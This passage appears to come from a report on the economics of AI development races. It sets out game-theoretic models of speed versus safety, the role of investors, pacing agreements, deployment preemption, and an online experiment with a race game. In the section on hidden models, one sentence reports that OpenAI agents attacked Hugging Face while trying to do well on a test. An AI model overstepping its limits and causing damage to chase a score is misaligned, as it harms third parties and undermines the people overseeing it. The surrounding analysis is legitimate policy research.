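The two rivals together spend about 36 over the expected length of the race, twice as much as the single owner. Each would be better off if both kept to a speed of 0.18. But if one company chooses 0.18, the other does best by choosing 0.32, which raises its value to 36 and cuts the slower company's to 25. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with payoffs derived from the costs and the prize.

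### What investors change in the example

The last row of the table is an extreme case, because the investors pay half the cost and get nothing back, whereas real investors want shares. If they pay half the cost and take half the prize, each company's V and c both halve, so its best speed doesn't change and h returns to 0.36. Investors' money therefore speeds up this race only if they pay a larger fraction of the cost than they take of the prize.

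Outside money can speed up a race even when investors pay a fair price and none of them asks for speed. Suppose each company's investors agree to pay half its research costs in return for a fixed share of the prize, set so that they just break even. That share is about 26%, and each company then chooses a hazard of 0.52. Once the deal is signed, the company pays half of each extra dollar of research but keeps 74% of the prize, so it goes faster than it would with only its own money. At that price the investors would prefer it to go slower, because they pay half the cost of the extra speed and receive only about a quarter of what it brings. Investors with enough control could prevent the speed-up.

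The companies' speeds also depend strongly on how the prize is split. If the winner gets 75 and the loser 25, instead of 100 and nothing, the two rivals choose 0.22 without investors' help, which is close to the single owner's speed. With an equal split they choose 0.10, which is slower than the single owner, because each hopes the other will do the work. Investors and founders who expect one company to take the whole market therefore have a reason to race, but that reason disappears if they are wrong.

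*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveys the economics of competition and invention and finds no single prediction that holds in all conditions. More competition generally strengthens the incentive to invent when the inventor gets exclusive rights and weakens it when rivals are free to use the same invention, with exceptions in both cases. An AI company whose rivals match its models within months is closer to the second case, unless its lead helps it build the next model sooner.

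In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied when companies release AI that may be unsafe and found a similar split. A first-mover advantage can make companies release too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a company may also wait too long, to free-ride on its rivals' experience.

The effect of the number of companies depends on whether each company pays its cost every year until the race ends, as in Lee and Wilde, or once at the start, as in Loury. The table below extends the example without investors to both cases, with each payment equal to 100h².

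| Companies | Hazard of each, yearly cost | Expected wait | Hazard of each, single payment | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.4 years | 0.35 | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.8 years | 0.32 | 1.0 years |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.6 years | 0.30 | 0.8 years |

Venture capital can shorten the wait in either case by paying for another contestant, whether or not it makes the existing ones work harder.

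The rivals move faster than would maximize their joint profit, but the public may still benefit from the speed, as patients would if the prize were a vaccine. Patent-race models leave out the possibility that the invention itself is dangerous.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which teams can move faster by taking fewer precautions. A journal published it in 2016. They made these assumptions:

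- Each team has a level of skill, which chance puts anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, its skill minus its safety, builds the first powerful AI.
- That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e measures hostility. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

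When μ is large, who wins depends mostly on skill, and teams gain little by taking fewer precautions. In the cases below, μ is 1, so the largest possible difference in skill counts for as much as dropping every precaution.

If two fully hostile teams know neither their own skill nor their rival's, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning in place of the rival is worth s, the safety level, so the team gains 0.01·s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, an average loss of 0.005. The gain equals the loss at s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. For n teams, the same reasoning gives s = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1.

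If all the teams know one another's skill, the best team wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. Suppose the skills are 0.9 and 0.7 and hostility is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety equal to its lead divided by the hostility, which is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. To overtake it, the other team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and would then expect no more than the 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). With a hostility of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

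Averaged over all levels of skill, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any skill | Each knows only its own | All skills are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The comparisons are more useful than the levels.

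Lower hostility always reduces the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing it through trust, shared discoveries, joint projects and common aims. A company's financing can also affect hostility. An investor who holds shares in only one team, and expects them to be worthless if a rival wins, loses the same amount whether the rival succeeds or causes a disaster, so in purely financial terms that investor's hostility is 1. An investor who owns part of both teams loses less if the rival succeeds.

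More surprisingly, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Information can also reduce the danger, as Altman's complaint about the "fog of war" seems to suggest, depending on what a company learns. News that a rival is willing to pace itself can reassure a company, whereas news that the rival is nearly level can make it hurry. An outside evaluator who reports on safety practices without publishing the capabilities of unreleased models could in principle reassure companies without alarming them. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can also hinder trust and agreements.

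More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. With μ = 6 and a hostility of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. The winner among many teams is likely to be very skilled, and so does not need to take risks.

### Splitting an industry among more companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes limited money and chips the central constraint, whereas teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model don't run short of either. In the 2026 model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Work on safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe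 but delays AGI.

They found that splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Companies race once there are more than a critical number of them, even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

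A company can rationally stay in a race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. In an invented example, two companies are racing, and AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster worth −100 to each of them and a 40% chance of being worth 100 to the winner. Even a company certain to win would expect 40 − 60 = −20, so both would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out while its rival continues expects −60. If it stays in and has an even chance of winning, it expects 20 − 60 = −40, so it stays.

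The expected loss of 60 appears in both results and cancels out, so a disaster ten times as bad would not change the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports the same cancellation in a model of when to deploy AGI, where the size of a catastrophe that everyone shares does not deter the race. The argument also assumes that the company's own participation hardly changes the danger, as does a founder who says that others will build AI anyway. If joining raised the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%, the company would expect 10 − 80, or −70, and would do better to stay out.

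In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more money for each company always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few companies, because each has enough for both speed and safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when the number of companies is above the critical number. An investor who gives an existing company more money and one who pays for a new competitor may therefore affect safety in opposite ways. The three economists conclude that restricting computing power does not always help, and that governments might do better to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, or to fund a cautious public project.

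The model also suggests that companies have a reason to ask for a rule that slows all of them, because it would relieve each one of the pressure to cut safety to keep up. They could have this reason without being public-spirited or trying to shut out competitors.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of a common rule on how much computing companies devote to research. Each company chooses a fixed share, which applies from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies devote half of their computing to research, reach the end of this period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they devote 0.06% of their computing to research, take 69 months and run a 6% risk. If the rule can delay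 them by at most 12 months, the risk is still 47%.

Gan attributes this difference partly to each company counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and partly to the commercial prize each hopes to win by arriving early. In the model, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if it removes at least 0.083 from the accumulated hazard, while under a common rule 0.0025 is enough. Nearly all of the gap between these thresholds comes from the prize. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and then set the reward for arriving early at the level that makes companies race at that speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong the commercial contest would have to be to explain such a race, not how strong it is. The prize's share of the extra risk also varies with the order of the calculation, from 91% if Gan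 removes the contest before the other cause to 39% if he removes it after.

Here, each new company brings its own computing instead of taking a share of a fixed total. Research still rises from 11% of computing with two companies to 50% with three and to the 95% limit with four. When Gan assumed instead that every new company adds its own danger, each one could do less research as the number of companies grew, but the total risk rose in every case he calculated, up to five companies.

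Both papers consider what happens when one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that rivals should slow down too if the company can convincingly commit to slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to lose, and by speeding up if it is small. One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. In the two-company example, when one company slows from 0.36 to 0.18, the other slows only to 0.32.

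Gan also tested a rule that raises the share of every company's computing used for safety from 5% to 25%. The risk under racing fell from 75% to 54%, but the companies lost part of the benefit by putting the rest of their computing into research. For the same reason, he expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which leading companies accepted safety audits but no limit on how fast they develop. Even his common rule is based only on what the companies stand to lose, so a rule that also counted the public's losses might be stricter.

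### When customers pay for safety

All of these models assume that a company loses something by being safer. Amodei's "race to the top" assumes that companies can also gain from it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studied how this could happen through sales to businesses. An AI provider sells access to its model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

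The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer, which benefits every customer. It then bargains with each customer over the fee. After that, the customers can pay for more safety training themselves before they compete for sales.

Tsoy found that the customers generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer errors gains business from other agencies, which doesn't add to the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because bargaining leaves part of the value it creates with its customers. For example, a safety improvement might cost the provider 30 and be worth 10 to each of five customers, so the industry would gain 20. If the provider can collect only half of the 50 in higher fees, it gets 25, which is less than the improvement costs, so it doesn't make it.

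Minimum safety standards never reduced the total spent on safety in this model. If they were too strict, though, businesses might give up using AI or the provider might leave the market. A subsidy to the provider could correct its underspending, and taxes on the companies that benefit could pay for part of the subsidy.

Competition can thus favour safety when paying customers suffer from the errors and can tell which product has fewer of them. Tsoy analysed only these ordinary errors, not catastrophic risks. A travel agency has little reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people. The model also has only one provider, so it can't show whether competition between OpenAI and Anthropic would make either company safer.

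### What a single choice leaves out

A company that chooses its speed once can't respond when a rival slows down or catches up. It also can't promise to pace for as long as its rival does, or speed up again if the rival breaks the agreement. The economist Reinganum objected early on that a company which a rival may beat at any moment must be able to adjust its spending during the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, two companies can change their speed at every date.

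In the patent-race models, a company's chance of success at any moment also depends only on its present spending, so a company with ten years of research behind it is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than a newcomer that spends the same amount. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) adds the effect of past research. In its model, the company that is behind eventually works harder than the leader, which agrees with some real races. For example, after the company Celera set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome first, the publicly funded Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. If AI companies behave in the same way, a leader can't count on its rivals to give up, and its own progress may make them speed up.

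These models mostly leave out investors as players. The example above represents them only as a lower cost, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider only how many resources a company has. Real investors decide which companies can compete, and they can attach conditions to their money, as Amazon did with OpenAI. If such a condition made early success worth 20 more to each of the two companies in the example, the prize would rise from 100 to 120 and each company's hazard from 0.36 to 0.43.

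## Models in which rivals can watch each other and slow down

Models in which each company chooses its speed only once may make a race look harder to stop than it is, because companies in these models cannot slow down on the condition that their rivals do too.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. In the model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment. Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit.

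Safety research and the institutions that deal with AI also advance, at a steady speed g that is slower than the speed of racing companies. The level they have reached is the safety threshold. While the more capable company is at or below it, no disaster can happen. Once that company is above it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow with the company's distance above the threshold. If the companies pause above the threshold, the danger lasts until safety work catches up with the AI models that already exist.

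A company earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how much a company gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, a year of racing raises a company's profit by 35% if the rival stands still and by 10.5% if the rival races too.

To see how this works, suppose that the hazard is the same number λ at any distance above the threshold, that g is 0.5 and that the discount rate r is 20% a year. (These values are invented.) Both companies start level on the threshold. If both pace, each moves at speed g and its profit grows by g(α − β), or 5% a year. In multiples of a company's current yearly profit, that is worth

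1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 0.15 = 6.7

If both race, profit grows by 10% a year, but they rise above the threshold at once. The hazard reduces the value of future profit in the same way as discounting does, so racing is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.1 + λ)

Pacing is worth more when λ exceeds the extra growth that the companies get by racing together, which is (1 − g)(α − β), or 5% a year here.

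A 5% hazard means a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. The companies are indifferent at that point because they count only their own lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also counted some of society's losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

### Why companies that prefer pacing may still race

No single company can choose either of the two outcomes compared above, since each controls only its own speed. Whether a company would break away depends on what its rival would do next.

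If both companies are pacing and one speeds up, the rival sees this immediately and races too. The first company never builds a lead and ends up with the value of joint racing, so it has no reason to speed up when the hazard is above 5%. When the hazard is lower, pacing can't last. A slower rival only helps a company that races, so racing gets it at least the value of joint racing whatever the rival does.

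Suppose both are racing, and one, slightly ahead and on the threshold, considers slowing down. If the rival won't respond, the leader loses (1 − g)α, or 15 percentage points of yearly growth. This loss is larger than before because the rival's progress continues to reduce the leader's profit. In return, the leader avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, so slowing down is worthwhile only if λ is above 15%.

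These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 6.7 | 8.3 | Only racing |
| 10% a year | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% a year | 6.7 | 3.3 | Only pacing |

The result has the same form in the general case, where the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold. An effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount, replaces λ. Racing is the only equilibrium when the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing and pacing are both equilibria from there up to (1 − g)α, and pacing is the only equilibrium above that.

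In the middle region, both companies would be better off pacing but can still be stuck in a race. Suppose the hazard is 10% and a company on the threshold is half a year's work ahead. If it slows to the speed of safety research, its rival catches up in a year. If the rival then paces as well, slowing is worth 6.1 times the leader's current yearly profit, compared with 5.0 for racing at once. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race again too, and slowing is worth only 4.8. At a hazard of 20%, slowing is worth more than racing even if the rival never paces, at 3.5 times current yearly profit compared with 3.3.

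Some company leaders have described themselves in ways that fit the middle region. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if all his competitors paused, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, however, while nobody is offering the pause.

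Companies in the middle region don't need anyone to enforce a pacing agreement. Each can pace as long as the other has always paced, and race forever after any breach, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races, and it deters a breach whenever both companies prefer pacing to racing. In a true prisoner's dilemma played once, no such promise would work.

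The companies also have to begin pacing in time. If they are level but already above the threshold, they must pause and bear the hazard without any growth until safety work catches up. In the example with a 10% hazard, a pause of T years followed by pacing is worth 3.33 + 3.33·exp(−0.3T), which falls below 5, the value of racing, once T exceeds 2.3 years. If safety work needs longer than that to catch up, two companies that would have paced earlier will race. At a hazard of 20%, they would accept a pause of up to four years.

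Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because companies give up less growth by matching its speed. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example would drop from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. Patience also makes pacing easier if the hazard grows with distance, because the worst of the danger in a race comes late. The model has no investors, but they could affect how patient companies are. A fund that must sell its shares within about ten years has a reason to discount later dangers, unless the buyers will take those dangers into account.

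If α is larger than the sum of the discount rate and the hazard, the two companies can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing along the threshold. Companies could therefore keep to an agreement that still exposes everyone else to a danger that pacing would have avoided.

### Hidden models and slow news

The analysis so far assumes that each company sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, companies have internal AI models that outsiders learn about only on release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which a model stays hidden for a fixed period of L years before its release. A company that breaks a pacing agreement can then race for L years while its rival still paces. When the rival finds out and races too, the first company keeps a lead of (1 − g)L.

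With a hazard of 10% and the other numbers as before, breaking away in secret is worth 10 − 5·exp(−0.1L), where L is the delay in years. This is 5 with no delay and reaches 6.7, the value of pacing, at a delay of about four years, so pacing can last if the delay is shorter. The limit is only eight months at a hazard of 6%, and there is no limit at 15% or above. Joint racing can also last at any delay, so good visibility makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

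A company can therefore gain by committing to reveal its internal progress. The two economists suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company could do this, and they name METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models. That is the first step of Amodei's plan. In the model, though, only what rivals learn matters, so an evaluator who found that a company had broken its word but kept the finding confidential would not help.

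The model also treats hidden AI models as harmless until their release. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, which suggests that AI models can cause damage outside ordinary customer use. If unreleased models are dangerous, secrecy hides some of the risk as well as some of the progress.

In the earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, a company that stops developing can never start again. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both companies have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes further than it would if its rival stood still. If each learns of the other's stop only after a long enough delay, both may race until a disaster happens, because a company that stops first lets its rival pull ahead and remains in danger in the meantime.

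In an extension of the model, the rival may be a company that would never stop. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When it is somewhat higher, the companies may either stop together or race to disaster. In this range, faster news makes it safer to stop first, but it also gives each company less to lose by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait for proof, both will keep going.

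In one example, with a very high hazard and about an 8% chance that the rival would ever stop, an agreement to stop on the same date can hold only if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average. Once the average delay is less than about 0.6 periods, it pays to stop first. A moderately quick inspection scheme could therefore do worse than either a slow one or a very quick one.

Delay is also the main obstacle to a pause between countries. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) found that a pause lasts only while each side can detect a secret advance and respond in time, and that growing computing power keeps shortening the time available.

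### What pulls three companies forward

The companies in Gan's model of the industry can't respond to one another in this way, because each commits a fixed share of its computing to research. In the model, three competing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. The risk of catastrophe under that rule is about 6%, and it falls to 4.1% if every company must also put 25% of its computing into safety.

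A company that arrives one month later gets its profits a month later, which costs it 0.25% of their value, and loses ground in the contest for the commercial prize, which costs another 2.5%. It therefore accepts the delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated hazard by at least 2.75 percentage points. Because each company causes only a third of the industry's hazard, a month's delay by all three would have to remove about 8.3 points before any one of them would choose to delay alone. Under a common rule, no company loses ground and each benefits from the full reduction in hazard, so a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

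The next table shows what happens when Gan removes the contest, the uncounted share of the hazard, or both. The percentages are each company's share of computing spent on research and the resulting risk of catastrophe.

| | Each company counts a third of the hazard it adds | Each company counts all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Contest for the prize | 50% research, 75% risk | 3.1% research, 33% risk |
| No contest | 0.33% research, 12% risk | 0.06% research, 6% risk |

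The contest accounts for 91% of the extra risk if Gan removes it first but only 39% if he removes it second, because the two causes, the contest and the uncounted hazard, multiply each other's effects. Counting only a third of the hazard triples the weight of every reason for speed, including the contest, so neither order is more correct. The average of the two orders is 65%. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the average would be 44%, and the uncounted hazard would account for more of the extra risk than the contest.

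Most of the inputs are assumptions. Besides the 18 months and the 75%, Gan took the number of companies from the AI Futures Project's scenario, along with a 40% risk when assessors and a government cap it. He assumed that computing doubles every six months, that each company uses 5% of its computing for safety, and that the prize makes up half of what the companies ultimately stand to gain. At the strength of contest that makes companies race at the assumed speed, a company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of the prize, instead of one in three. For some inputs, no strength of contest produces the assumed speed, for example when the dangerous period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.

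The results depend heavily on how much a head start counts. If it counts half as much, the companies take 29 months and the risk is 49%. If it counts twice as much, they take less than 15 months and the risk is 81%. Investors could speed up a race by offering the leading company more money on better terms than its rivals, which would make a small lead worth more than it would be from customers alone. Gan does not model investors, so funding records would be needed to check whether this happens.

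Gan's figures also suggest that one company's restraint achieves little because its two rivals' models remain dangerous, and an accident at either company would ruin everyone. When one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, just over a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. If the other two didn't react, the risk would be about 61%, so only about four points of the reduction come from the rivals cutting their research from 50% to 35% of computing. The rest comes from the first company's own models being less dangerous.

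Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a company that convincingly commits to going slower. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the slower race that follows can leave all the companies better off. Gan agrees that rivals would slow down in this case but disagrees about how much, and his estimate depends on the prize he assumes.

### Publishing every finding at once

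In Gan's model, full openness would slow the race as much as the common rule. If every company publishes its findings about capabilities immediately, no company can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each company's research also moves all three forward together, so a company that adds to the danger raises it at all three and has to take the whole increase into account. With both causes of the race gone, average research falls to 0.06% of computing.

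Supporters of open-source AI usually expect nearly the opposite. Marc Andreessen wants open-source projects in the race because he thinks they will make it faster. But developers often publish a finished model without the research behind it, and Gan lists other ways real releases fall short of his ideal case. Delaying publication gives the publisher a head start as long as the delay, and companies can keep part of their research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals.

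The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the model also leaves out the harm that criminals or hostile states could do with published findings. Full openness would also remove the prize that investors are paying for. A venture capital firm with shares in one developer would have little reason to fund research that immediately helped every competitor, and it would probably resist full openness.

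This kind of openness differs from what outside evaluators provide. An evaluator can report how capable a company's models are without explaining how the company built them. Rivals can then respond to the company's progress but can't copy it, so they still compete for the lead.

### When a company expects its rival to deploy anyway

The most pessimistic of these models concerns the last step, the decision to put a very powerful AI into use. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, David Tan, who works on finance, considers two players that can each deploy it first. Deployment costs I. The AI is safe with probability π and is then worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise a disaster costs each player D, whoever caused it. The expected results are:

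- Leader: (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I
- Follower: S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)·D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. This is the cancellation described earlier for companies that stay in a race they wish nobody had started. A player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)·π), which does not depend on D.

Suppose that I is 10, π is 80%, D is 200 and the winner takes everything. A player then prefers leading to following once V is above 12.5, but leading has a positive expected value only when V is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If V is 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 40, so each rushes to deploy although both would be better off if neither deployed. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the region would stretch from 12.5 to 512.5.

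The rush is worse if a player thinks it is more careful than its rival, and both players can think so, although at least one must be wrong. Suppose a player puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 82% and its rival's at 80%. With D at 200, this belief adds 4 to the value of going first, and the player prefers to lead once V is above 7.3. With D at 2,000, it adds 40, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy an AI of no commercial value just to prevent its rival from deploying one. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The argument that careful companies must stay in front then becomes a reason for haste, and the reason grows stronger the more a company fears disaster.

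The result depends heavily on what happens when a player holds back. In the model, its rival then deploys at the same moment, with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. But the rival might also hold back, in which case both get 0. With V at 50, waiting is then better if the chance of the rival holding back is above 75% when D is 200, or above 7.5% when D is 2,000. A larger disaster therefore makes waiting more attractive if the rival might also wait, which reverses the model's main conclusion.

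Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and he proposes two ways to change them. One is for a regulator to require a deposit from the company that deploys, which it forfeits if independent assessors have not certified the AI as safe. The deposit would have to be 2D to make the companies wait until deployment is worthwhile for both of them together. Tan acknowledges that this is impossible if D is the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still delay deployment. The other way is to share the prize. In the example where D is 200, guaranteeing the follower 44% of the prize has the same effect as the full deposit.

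He expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race, because a company that knows its rival is far behind has time to wait. Near the end, monitoring could intensify the race, because a company that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first. He therefore wants monitoring combined with a shared prize.

### When rivals might slow down without a government

The three main models agree that companies left to themselves can develop AI faster than is good even for the companies. They also agree that a large reward for being first makes this worse. They differ on most of what would help:

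| | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Gan | *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each company chooses | Its speed, at every moment | One research share, for good | When to deploy |
| Greater danger | Can turn a race into pacing | Slows each company somewhat | Does not delay deployment |
| One company holds back | Its rival may match it fully | Its rivals slow a little | Its rival deploys |
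| Better safety research | Makes pacing easier | Makes companies race faster, which cancels part of the benefit | Makes deployment safer but also brings it forward |
| A voluntary agreement | Can hold if breaches show quickly | Breaks down | Breaks down |

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether a company can respond to what its rival does. In Gan's model, a company that signs a pledge gains by breaking it, since the others have already fixed their research shares and cannot punish it. The same pledge may hold if rivals can watch each other and respond. AI companies are somewhere between these cases, since they can change how they use their computing within weeks but commit to data centres years ahead.

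The models also differ on whether a smaller accident would make companies slow down. Tan predicts that such a warning would change little, because it only raises the players' estimate of D. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher estimate of the hazard can move companies from a region where only racing lasts to one where pacing can last. The attack on Hugging Face helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, and Anthropic later delayed a training run. This is evidence that warnings can have some effect, though only one company is known to have delayed anything, and the delay was short.

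To slow down without government involvement, companies must therefore believe that the danger to their own future profits outweighs the growth they give up. They must also learn of a breach before it produces a decisive lead, and expect their rivals to respond to restraint with restraint. Altman's remark about the "fog of war" suggests that companies are some way from meeting these conditions. Outside evaluators could make breaches easier to detect if their reports reached competitors. They can't build trust in the same way, because a report on what a rival has built doesn't show how it would react to a slowdown.

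Trust is harder when there are more companies. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their argument for stopping in time extends to any number of companies, as long as each sees immediately when another stops and all know one another to be rational. But if a company thinks each rival is only 90% likely to match its restraint, and the rivals choose independently, it can be only 59% confident that five rivals will all do so.

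Both papers by the two economists also assume that everyone knows the size of the hazard, but the people who run and finance AI companies disagree widely about it. With the cutoffs of 5% and 15% from the example, a company that puts the hazard at 1% a year will race whatever its rivals do. A company that puts it at 10% would slow down if its rival did too, but will race against the first company. Only a company that puts it above 15% would slow down alone. Evidence about how dangerous the models are could therefore slow the race as much as evidence about who is ahead, if it convinces the company that sees the least danger.

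## Experiments in which people and AI models play the race

In the models so far, companies work out which speed serves them best. People may not reason that way, and an experiment can test what they do when speed brings immediate gains and the danger comes later. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race.

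### The rules of the race game

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe takes a company one step forward and Unsafe takes it one and a half. Each round also pays a small sum in an experimental currency, of which 100 units were worth £2. A player's payment for the round depends on both choices:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
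|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

In each round, a player earns 1.4 more by choosing Unsafe than by choosing Safe, whatever the rival does. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, two players who choose Unsafe also earn more per round than two who choose Safe, so only the risk at the end can make choosing Unsafe a mistake.

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The player with more steps then wins a prize of 100. If the players tie, each gets 50. A winner may suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in the race, and in a tie both players face this risk. The risk is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for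 example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% risk. The loser gets no prize but keeps the round payments, with no risk of a setback.

### When the risk outweighs the prize

Suppose a race stops after five rounds. Two players who always choose Safe tie, and each gets 50 for the tie and 5 for the rounds. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival has 112 before the risk, which is the prize plus five payments of 2.4, and the rival keeps 3. If both always choose Unsafe, each has 60 before the risk. One player's average result is then:

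| Player's plan and rival's plan | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 100.8 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 54 | 24 | 6 |

Against a rival who always chooses Safe, always choosing Unsafe has a higher expected payoff than always choosing Safe only while the maximum risk is below 51%, where 112 × (1 − risk) falls to 55. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, it has a higher expected payoff up to a maximum risk of 95%, because always choosing Safe yields only 3. At maximum risks of 60% and 90%, a player limited to these two plans does best by matching the rival, as in the versions of the pacing game where the outcome depends on trust.

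Players can also mix their choices. One Unsafe round and four Safe ones are enough to finish half a step ahead of a rival who always chooses Safe. Even if the maximum risk is 90%, the player's risk is only 18%, and the average payoff is 87 (106.4 × 0.82). Losing can also be better than tying. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then switches to Unsafe finishes half a step behind and keeps 8.6 for certain, while staying level would bring 6.

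### What people chose

The two researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. They were in their late twenties on average, and 44% were South African. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe this often:

| Maximum risk | People analysed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

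The results did not support two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han made before collecting any data. They expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and they expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to affect how often that person chose Unsafe.

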